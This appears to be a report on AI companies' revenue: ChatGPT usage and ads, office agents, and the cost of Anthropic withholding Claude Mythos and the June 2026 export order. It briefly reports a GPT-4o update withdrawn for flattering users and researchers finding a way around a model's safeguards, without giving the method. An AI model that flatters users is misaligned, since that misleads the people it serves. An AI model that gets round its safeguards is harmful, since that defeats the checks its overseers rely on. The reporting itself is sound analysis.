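*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what consumers do with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and used AI models to sort them by topic. According to Grounding Page, a privacy filter processed the messages first, and the researchers tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

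Nearly 80 percent of the conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the study classed 4.2 percent of messages as programming, 1.9 percent as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent as games and role-play. Over the period, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent.

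The study covers ChatGPT's consumer product, so it leaves out most business use. It also ended just as OpenAI was adding Codex to consumer plans, and a coding agent can do hours of work after a single message. Later evidence is thinner. When OpenAI introduced Go worldwide in January 2026, it said subscribers in the first countries used the plan for writing, learning, making images and solving problems. More than 60 percent of American AI users say they use AI for work, according to MediaPost. This is consistent with the study, because people who use AI for work may still send more messages about other things.

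Programming's small share of messages doesn't mean it earns little money. Suppose ChatGPT had only 1,000 users:

| Users | Messages each per month | Monthly price | Messages | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950 who ask everyday questions for free | 100 | $0 | 95,000 | $0 |
| 40 who pay for help with writing and advice | 100 | $20 | 4,000 | $800 |
| 10 programmers | 400 | $100 | 4,000 | $1,000 |

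Here programming accounts for 56 percent of revenue but 4 percent of messages, close to its share in the study. The real split is unknown, but OpenAI's pricing suggests it expects people to pay most for help with work. Everyday text chat is free and unlimited. Individuals who reach certain limits can buy extra credits, which OpenAI says they can use for Codex, the office agent ChatGPT Work, and add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

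### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for US users of the free and Go plans. By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Advertising revenue has kept growing since its run-rate reached $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the run-rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The earlier figure is the better guide because the later one is extrapolated from a seasonal peak. The $2 billion equals about 4 percent of OpenAI's total run-rate at the end of September. OpenAI expects advertising to provide 36 percent of revenue by 2030, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*.

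That forecast requires effective ads, and the early evidence is mixed. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion, several advertising agencies had said they weren't seeing results. In March, OpenAI reported that few users dismissed the ads and that its measures of consumer trust had not fallen.

OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation, earlier ones, and how the user has responded to ads before, according to Business Today (2026). A person looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Friar (2026) argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that such offers are most valuable when someone is close to a decision. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a reason to build a model that remembers its users and helps them compare products, but little reason to build an agent that can work alone on software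 for eight hours.

Advertising also gives companies a reason to keep answers cheap. A free user brings in $1.80 a year in advertising, or 15 cents a month. In mid-2025, people sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 100 a month for each weekly user. If free users send that many, advertising earns about 0.15 cents per message. A typical chat question costs 2.4 cents at the API price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, about 16 times as much. The computing costs less than the API price, but advertising revenue would still have to grow a great deal to pay for giving everyone a frontier model.

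### Engagement and emotional attachment

Critics worry that consumer revenue rewards companies for keeping people chatting, even when it is bad for them. The incentive is strongest in advertising, because free users who chat more see more ads. Plus subscribers pay the same fee however much they chat, and more chatting raises OpenAI's costs. But OpenAI still gains when they don't cancel, and one way to keep them is to build a chatbot they become attached to.

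Some evidence suggests that OpenAI feels this pressure. In late 2025, Friar told investors that content moderation had slightly reduced engagement, according to iTiger. OpenAI planned to verify users' ages so it could loosen the limits for adults. In her January essay, Friar wrote that use becomes "deeper and more persistent" as AI turns into a habit, and that this predictability strengthens the business.

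Training a model to please users can go wrong even if nobody intends to make them dependent on it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered people too much. The company said it had focused too heavily on short-term feedback.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. In response, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free vs Plus vs Pro*. Before the retirement, OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Since only subscribers could choose it, that might have been about 2 percent of subscribers, which was too few to affect revenue much.

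The usage study also suggests that companionship is a small part of ChatGPT's business. Relationships, personal reflection, games and role-play together made up 2.3 percent of messages, though that is still nearly 60 million a day. That share may understate users' attachment to ChatGPT, because someone who relies on it for company may spend much of the time talking about everyday things such as work or dinner.

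OpenAI's advertising principles say that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that advertisers can't influence answers or see conversations, according to PPC Land. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It has trained GPT-5.6 not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). These limits don't apply to adults, who buy most of the subscriptions.

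The same announcement says the model gives shorter answers and corrects users when agreeing wouldn't help. In the company's example, though, a brief answer about the weather ends with an offer to watch the forecast and send an alert. An alert could be useful to a cyclist, but it also brings them back to ChatGPT.

NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that promises like these need outside checks. It proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who align the models. Anthropic attacked chatbot advertising in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic "dishonest" and said it sold an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He argued that free access lets many more people benefit from AI. That is a fair defence of having ads, but it doesn't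 address the concern about the incentives they create.

### How much consumer revenue depends on the newest models

The free and Go plans don't include OpenAI's best models. The table shows what each plan offered in late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Luna is the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, Terra is the middle one, and Astra is the strongest GPT-6 model.

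| Plan | Best model in ordinary chat | Best model listed for Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

ChatGPT's free audience has kept growing even though free users get weaker models. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* that OpenAI had already stopped automatically sending free and Go users' harder questions to its reasoning models when GPT-5.2 was current. ChatGPT still added about 300 million weekly users between February and October 2026.

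For many everyday questions, the difference between models is now small. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions about finance, medicine and law, answers containing an error were 62 percent less common with Luna than with an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 percent less common with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people would not pay an extra $20 a month for Sol's lower error rate alone. However, even Luna was only a few months old by October, so a long pause in developing new models would eventually affect free users too.

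Go and advertising together provide about 8 to 15 percent of consumer revenue in the two invented mixes above. The rest comes from Plus and Pro, which include the newest models, but OpenAI would keep much of that revenue even without those models. A Plus subscriber who mostly wants help with letters might keep paying for last year's model, unless a rival such as Gemini offered a better one.

Withholding only the most advanced coding and agent abilities would cost OpenAI less. Pro provides 11 to 30 percent of consumer revenue in the two mixes. Some Pro subscribers don't need those abilities and some Plus subscribers do, and a rough guess is that the two groups bring in equal revenue. If so, about $600 million to $1.5 billion of OpenAI's quarterly consumer revenue depends on those abilities.

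## Agents for office work: Claude Cowork, ChatGPT Work and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft released agents for office work in 2026. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks in documents, spreadsheets, browsers and business software. None of the three companies has published its agent's revenue, so most of the evidence is counts of users and seats.

### One task from start to finish

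Suppose a furniture importer receives 60 supplier invoices a month by email. A clerk normally checks each one against a spreadsheet of orders and enters it in the accounting system, so that a manager can approve the payment. An office-work agent might do the job like this:

1. It searches the mailbox, opens the attachments, and notes the supplier, order number and amount on each invoice.
2. It looks up the orders in the spreadsheet and finds that 55 of the amounts agree.
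3. It enters those 55 in the accounting system. The system has no direct connection for AI tools, so the agent works from pictures of the screen. It chooses where to click and what to type, then takes another picture to see what happened.
4. The system logs the agent out after the 31st entry. The agent logs back in, finds that this entry wasn't saved, and enters it again.
5. It looks into the other five invoices. Two are reminders about bills already in the system, and one is in euros. It can't explain the last two, so it drafts emails to the suppliers and leaves them for the clerk to check.

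The third step requires computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen. An agent doesn't need computer use when it has a direct connection to the software. ChatGPT Work, for example, launched with plugins for Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*). The agent also has to plan, because it must keep track of 60 invoices over more than a hundred steps.

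Recovering from errors matters most in long tasks. If an agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong and never notices, it has a 30 percent chance of finishing 120 steps with no uncorrected errors. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the chance rises to 89 percent.

An assistant that only answers questions needs much less of this. The clerk could paste an invoice and an order into a chat window and ask why the amounts differ, but would still have to do the typing. The distinction matters for restraint because a limit on computer use or on long unattended tasks would stop the agent without affecting the assistant. Companies rarely report revenue from the two separately.

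Office tasks can use as many tokens as coding tasks. Suppose the invoice job takes 120 calls to the model and starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions. In each call the model writes 300 tokens, and a new screenshot or document adds 1,700. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, the job costs $6.79, compared with $3.84 for the bug fix described earlier. But office workers don't seem to give agents many jobs like this yet. Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code average under $75 a month, which would pay for at most 11 such jobs.

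### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. In July, it brought the agent to phones and the web, with an option to run it in the cloud (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point."

That is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had far more customers to offer Cowork to. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when Cowork appeared, was more than 12 times its revenue a year earlier, when Claude Code appeared. "Adoption" also doesn't have to mean revenue, since a company can adopt Cowork by letting its staff try it in a plan it already pays for.

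As a rough comparison, Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $1 billion about nine months after its preview. If Cowork grew as quickly, its run-rate revenue reached $1 billion around October 2026, between 1 and 2 percent of Anthropic's total. Cowork could be earning several times that and still be a small part of the business.

There may never be a separate figure for Cowork, because Anthropic began merging it with the ordinary Claude app in September. The change lets users move from a question to a multi-step task in the same conversation, for the same monthly fee.

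### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, alongside the GPT-5.6 models. It can run tasks in the background on a schedule. OpenAI publishes user numbers for it only as a combined figure with Codex.

| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Products counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | under 1 million | Codex |
| Early June | over 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
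| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

*单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* (董), a Chinese-language report, gives the February and mid-July figures. *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* (鲍) gives the July 21 figure, and *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (新浪网, 2026) gives the last.

Most of the 35 million are probably not programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) estimated in June that knowledge workers made up about 20 percent of Codex's users, or one million people, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mainly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Even if the number of other users has tripled since then, from four million to 12 million, about 23 million people now use one of the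 two agents for something other than programming.

It's much harder to say what those people pay. OpenAI folded the separate Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on the day it launched ChatGPT Work, which introduced both agents to many people who had never looked for one. Free users can use Codex too, so some of the 35 million pay nothing. If one in ten of the 23 million bought a $20 plan because of the agents, OpenAI would earn $46 million a month from them, about 1.4 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. It would count that as consumer revenue, even though the subscribers were doing office work.

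Large employers could bring in more revenue. According to OpenAI, Uber began with a pilot of 1,000 employees and in October made ChatGPT Work available to more than 30,000. Neither company gave a price or said how many of the 30,000 use it.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft has the best figures for office AI, but they mostly cover an assistant rather than an agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid add-on to Microsoft's office software that answers questions, drafts documents and summarises meetings. Microsoft added an agent, also called Cowork, but made it generally available only in June 2026.

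In January, Microsoft published a count of paid Copilot seats for the first time. It reported 15 million, or about 3.3 percent of the 450 million Microsoft 365 seats that businesses pay for, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out that the count leaves out consumer subscriptions and people who use the more basic Copilot Chat.

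By the end of July, Microsoft had more than 30 million paid seats, and it said it had added more than twice as many in the latest quarter as in the previous one. At least 10 million of the 15 million new seats therefore came between April and June, mostly before the agent was widely available. Many customers were evidently willing to pay for an assistant without the agent.

Microsoft doesn't disclose Copilot's revenue, but it is probably between $5.4 billion and $10.8 billion a year. The higher figure is for 30 million seats at $30 a month, the price when the product launched in 2023. Companies that buy seats by the hundred thousand rarely pay the list price, so the lower figure uses $15.

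Revenue from Microsoft 365's business subscriptions gives a weak check on this. It grew 17 percent in the quarter to September, up from 14 percent the quarter before (16 percent after adjusting for a one-off item a year earlier), according to *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026). So the new seats have not yet changed the growth of the whole business much. This will also be harder for outsiders to track in future, because Microsoft now reports these subscriptions in the same $76.8 billion segment as its Azure cloud.

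Part of the agent's revenue comes from metered charges, which Microsoft introduced for Cowork in July. Thousands of customers were paying them by the end of that month. Over the next quarter, the number of Copilot customers using metered credits grew by more than 75 percent, and daily users of Copilot rose by nearly half (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft did not give a new seat count or any dollar amounts. Metered billing is switched on by default for small businesses from December 1, so part of any later rise will come from customers who didn't switch it off.

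The companies that restraint would affect most may receive little of Copilot's revenue. Microsoft uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot, but it says one of its own small models is comparable to GPT-5.6 for the most common Excel tasks and costs much less. If OpenAI withheld its best office agent, Microsoft could still sell most of Copilot's current features.

### Customer-service agents

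Companies also use AI to answer their customers. Some of these systems only reply to questions, while others can issue a refund or change a booking. Reliable figures for this revenue are scarce because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports it separately.

Microsoft gave the most concrete number in July, when it said that the use of metered credits for customer service had quadrupled in a quarter, but it didn't give the starting level. Revenue from Dynamics 365, the business applications that include its customer-service software, grew by only 13 percent over the year, so the credits were probably still a small part of that revenue.

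### Business revenue without coding

The companies don't report revenue from office work separately, so the best available estimate is their business revenue minus their coding revenue. The table shows this estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue outside coding | $5.9 billion | $8.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Minus non-coding revenue from individuals | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
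| Anthropic's business revenue outside coding | $4.2 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
| OpenAI's business revenue outside coding | $2.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Both companies | $6.7 billion | $10.3 billion | $13.9 billion |

The first row uses the earlier estimate that coding provides 35 to 65 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The second is based on the assumption that individuals who use Claude for anything other than coding provide 5 to 10 percent. The OpenAI figures are based on business revenue of $4.9 billion, with an assumed quarter to half of it coming from coding.

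In the middle case, about half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined business revenue comes from uses other than coding. This figure is very uncertain, mostly because Anthropic's coding share is estimated from usage data more than a year old. The totals also combine Anthropic's cloud sales, which are reported gross, with OpenAI's, which are reported net. The table excludes Microsoft's Copilot revenue because some of it goes to OpenAI and Anthropic and would be counted twice.

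Only part of the $10.3 billion comes from office-work agents. The rest comes from chat seats, customer-service bots, image generation, and software that sends documents to a model to be summarized. If Cowork earns $1 billion a year, that is about $250 million a quarter, or 3 to 4 percent of Anthropic's $7.2 billion. But other companies also build office agents on Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs, and nobody outside the two developers can see how much those agents bring in.

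As a rough guess, agents account for 5 to 30 percent of the middle estimate, or about $0.5 billion to $3 billion a quarter for the two companies together. The lower end would mean that Cowork and ChatGPT Work have barely begun to earn money and that few API customers run office agents at scale. The upper end would require API customers who run office agents to spend far more than Cowork's users do.

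### Will office work grow like coding?

Lorica doubts that it will, because cheaper code can lead companies to build more software, but faster claims processing doesn't produce more claims. He thinks faster contract review may not produce more contracts either.

If the furniture importer has 100 jobs a month like the one above and gives 10 of them to an agent, at $6.79 each, the developer earns $68 a month. Once the agent does all 100, the developer earns $679. If a new model then cuts the cost per task by 40 percent, as Anthropic says Opus 5.5 did, and the importer has no more invoices to reconcile, revenue falls to $407. A software company might instead spend the savings on features it had put off.

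Revenue grew tenfold before it hit the limit. We should therefore expect rapid early growth whether or not Lorica is right, so Cowork's fast start isn't evidence against his view.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests two replies. The first is that the limit is very far away. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year, and its own annualised revenue in the third quarter was about 0.17 percent of that. Lorica rightly points out that this value isn't the same as revenue available to AI companies, but a small fraction of it would be enough. If agents took over 1 percent of the work and AI companies charged a tenth of its value, they would bring in $40 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's total annualised revenue.

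The other reply is that agents will take on longer and more complex work. After finishing the importer's invoices, an agent could compare suppliers' prices or forecast how much cash the company will need in March. The importer may never have paid anyone to do either. In that case cheaper office work would lead to more office work, as Lorica expects for software. But the importer has to find the forecast useful enough to pay for, and a forecast is harder to check than whether two amounts match.

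There is little evidence from employers, and it is consistent with either side. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40 percent had cut costs by less than 10 percent through AI, Axios reported in June. If office AI mainly reduces the amount of work, as Lorica suggests, companies should see savings, and many have seen only small ones. But the survey covered AI spending in general, and a company that used AI to do more work for the same money would also report low savings.

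Workers are more positive. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), they reported measurable value from using AI, although OpenAI sells the products and published the report before Cowork or ChatGPT Work came out. A trial of Copilot in England's National Health Service is the nearest thing to a field study. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day, and the service is now extending it to 505,000 people.

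Forty-three minutes is nearly a tenth of a working day, but whether saving it leads to more work getting done depends on the employer. A hospital with a waiting list could use the time to see more patients, while an accounts department with 60 invoices to process can't process more than 60. Lorica's distinction probably separates some kinds of office work from others, rather than office work from coding.

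The companies' own figures suggest that office agents are spreading quickly but that customers are slower to pay for heavy use. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that she expected office customers to take up metered pricing more slowly than programmers had. Her expectation fits the modest spending of Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code.

Employers that have already given every employee an agent will provide a better test of whether spending keeps growing. Once Uber finishes its rollout, its spending on ChatGPT Work can grow further only if the same employees give the agent more work. OpenAI hasn't sold the product long enough to show whether they will.

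## What withholding a capability cost: Claude Mythos and the export order of June 2026

Sales figures show what a capability earns, but not how customers would react to losing it. Two events at Anthropic in 2026 give some direct evidence. In April, the company chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. In June, it withdrew its two most advanced models for two and a half weeks because of US government export controls.

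### Who had access, and when

A data leak revealed Mythos in March, and Anthropic announced it the next month as a "step change" in capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release because of their ability to find security weaknesses. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. By early June, these partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

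| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the newest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more, subject to conditions |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone (Fable 5); vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 | Commerce Department imposes export controls | No customers |
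| June 26 | Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for some users | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns, a day after the controls end | Anyone (Fable 5); approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |

The June dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the count of US companies and agencies comes from Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

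Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same software flaws. Under the order, customers lost the model's coding, research and office skills as well as its hacking ability. The cost of withdrawing the whole model therefore probably overstates the cost of withholding cyber abilities alone over the same period.

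It wasn't voluntary restraint either. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable from the market.

### What customers could buy instead

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which cost half as much as Fable 5's $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic therefore kept about half the revenue from a customer who switched to Opus and used the same number of tokens.

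Customers could also buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but most couldn't get OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6. The government had asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic customers who wanted something better than Opus therefore had few alternatives.

By a rough calculation, the direct loss was probably small. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 full days. Anthropic's run-rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July. If it was $55 billion in mid-June, the company would have earned about $2.7 billion in those 18 days. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of that (an invented share, and a generous one for a model that had been on sale for three days), its sales would have been about $540 million. If all those customers used Opus instead, Anthropic lost about $270 million, or 2 percent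 of its second-quarter revenue.

The true loss may have been smaller. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22. For more than half of the 18 days, their use would have added to Anthropic's computing costs but not directly to its revenue.

### Revenue before, during and after

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but the June order doesn't explain the fall. All 18 days were in the second quarter, so any sales lost on those days lowered that quarter's revenue and made third-quarter growth look better. If we add $270 million to second-quarter revenue, growth rises to 150 percent in that quarter and falls to 43 percent in the next.

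The order could have caused the slowdown only if it affected customers after the models returned. Some might have decided, for example, that a supplier the government could switch off overnight was too risky. This seems especially plausible for companies outside the United States, since the order was aimed at foreigners.

The timing gives this explanation little support. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language article *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* reports that the financial site ZeroHedge estimated growth in August and September from the July run-rate and the quarter's revenue. The table compares that estimate with growth in the periods before and after.

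| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Monthly growth in revenue or run-rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to July | Released, then off the market for 18 days | 11 to 18% |
| August and September | On sale | 3 to 7% |
| October | On sale | 9 to 17% |

The first range depends on when in May Anthropic reached $47 billion. The last range compares ZeroHedge's estimate of $69 billion to $74 billion for the end of September with the $81 billion that Anthropic gave in a November filing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) also estimated that revenue barely grew from July to September.

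Growth was therefore weakest after Fable 5 had returned. The outage could still have had a delayed effect, since large companies can take months to change suppliers, and customers catching up on postponed work might have raised July's revenue. But it would be odd for an 18-day outage in June to have an effect that didn't appear until August and had faded by the end of October.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what the order cost. It did warn in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

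The closest thing to an outside estimate came from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that updated its financial model of Anthropic six days after the order. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left the company's central forecast for May 2027 unchanged, at a run-rate of $93 billion. FutureSearch reasoned that Claude Code was safe because it ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which was a little too simple, since Fable 5 was also available in Claude Code. The forecast also looks low now that Anthropic has reached $81 billion. But FutureSearch was probably right that a short ban would barely affect sales.

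The withdrawal very likely reduced revenue in June, but no loss in the published figures can be attributed to it. When a company's revenue more than doubles in a quarter, the growth can hide a loss of a few hundred million dollars.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Anthropic has put a figure on only one cause, the price cuts and discounts, which cost it about $600 million. Some of the cuts applied to the heaviest users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it kept the main prices but made rereading stored text 75 percent cheaper. Coding agents reread a great deal. If rereading cost four times as much as it does now, the bug fix described earlier would cost $6.54 instead of $3.84.

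Stronger rivals are a likely cause too. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 widely available in July, and its business revenue roughly doubled in the third quarter, rising by about $2.5 billion. Even if Anthropic had received all of that increase instead, its growth would have been only about 68 percent. OpenAI's gains therefore can't explain most of the fall from 144 percent, although cheaper models from other companies also took some business.

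The complaints about Claude Opus that Mowshowitz cites probably hurt too, but two of the three unpopular versions were already on sale in the second quarter, when revenue grew fastest. Complaints may matter more once customers have a good alternative, in which case this explanation overlaps with the previous one.

Data retention is the most relevant explanation for the cost of restraint because it follows from a safety measure. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. In its June statement, the company said this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that individual subscribers already had their data retained, so the change mainly affected businesses. A bank whose rules forbid suppliers from storing its data might have stayed on Opus, paying half as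 much per token, or switched to another provider.

Anthropic has not said how much revenue these terms cost it, but it has since relaxed them. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and checks it there automatically. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day retention. Anthropic presumably made these changes because more than a few customers objected.

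The evidence for a summer lull is weak. Growth also slowed in the third quarter of 2025, from 109 to 76 percent, but it slowed further in the fourth. The rebound in October 2026 could be seasonal, but better models and lower prices could also explain it.

My best guess is that competition, lower prices and the difficulty of growing so fast from a much larger base caused most of the damage. The retention terms probably contributed something. The June order might have contributed too, but there's no good evidence that it did.

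### One model, two products

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to anyone, and Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity or life-sciences work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that both use the same underlying model.

The difference is in the safeguards around it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable and its answers for signs of dangerous work. When they flag a request, an older model usually answers instead, so Anthropic can still earn something from it. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

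| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 | $40 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

The Mythos Preview price comes from *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a guide by the software vendor WaveSpeed. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic doesn't charge approved customers extra for the restricted abilities. Those abilities can still bring in revenue by attracting customers or getting them to use the model more, but none of the published figures separates Mythos from Fable.

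This arrangement costs Anthropic much less than keeping the whole model off the market, as it did in April and May. The safeguards seem to have little effect on performance for most work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

The main commercial cost probably comes from blocking harmless work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are likely to be safe, with a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added to get Fable 5 back on sale blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Finding a security flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Since coding brings in about half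 of Anthropic's revenue, even a restriction aimed only at hacking can affect its largest business.

The safeguards also took staff time. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

### Why a lasting withdrawal would cost more

Both events were short, and customers had reason to wait. Anthropic had said it wanted to make models like Mythos Preview more widely available, and it did so about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. In June, it told customers it was working to restore access as soon as possible. Few businesses would switch suppliers over such a short gap, particularly when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and they had hardly begun to depend on it.

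Anthropic's older models also protected its revenue, since most of the money that would have gone to Fable could go to Opus during a brief withdrawal. After a year without Fable, customers' next-best choice would probably be a rival's model, and few contracts would stop them from leaving, as Fried (2026) notes in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*.

Small effects on growth also compound. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue would grow by 10 percent a month with its best model on sale and by 8 percent without it. After one month without the model, monthly revenue would be 2 percent lower, which is easy to miss. After twelve months, it would be 20 percent lower.

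Investors seem to have worried more about the future than about lost sales in June. A contract that tracked the value of Anthropic's shares before they were listed fell 3.7 percent after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. A fall of that size in Anthropic's $965 billion May valuation would be about $36 billion, more than 100 times the $270 million estimated above. The contract was thinly traded, so the exact figure means little. FutureSearch also saw the main danger in unlikely outcomes. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, mostly because the ban might drag on. Anthropic listed in November.

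Withholding Mythos Preview from the public may have brought Anthropic some business, because it gave large companies a reason to work with Anthropic on security. If Anthropic was already short of computing capacity that spring, it would also have struggled to serve an expensive new model to everyone. Anthropic held back its best model for two months and still grew 144 percent in the second quarter, but how much faster it would have grown with a general release is unknown.

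### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was separate from the June order. It concerned what a customer could do with the models, and Anthropic didn't take any capability off the market.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. Business Standard's account of the warning gives no amount.

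By refusing two kinds of work, Anthropic risked losing everything else the Pentagon bought from it. The designation also affected companies that work with the Pentagon, so the revenue at stake could exceed what the Pentagon itself was paying. A contractor could have had to stop using Claude to write ordinary software, although neither side objected to that use.

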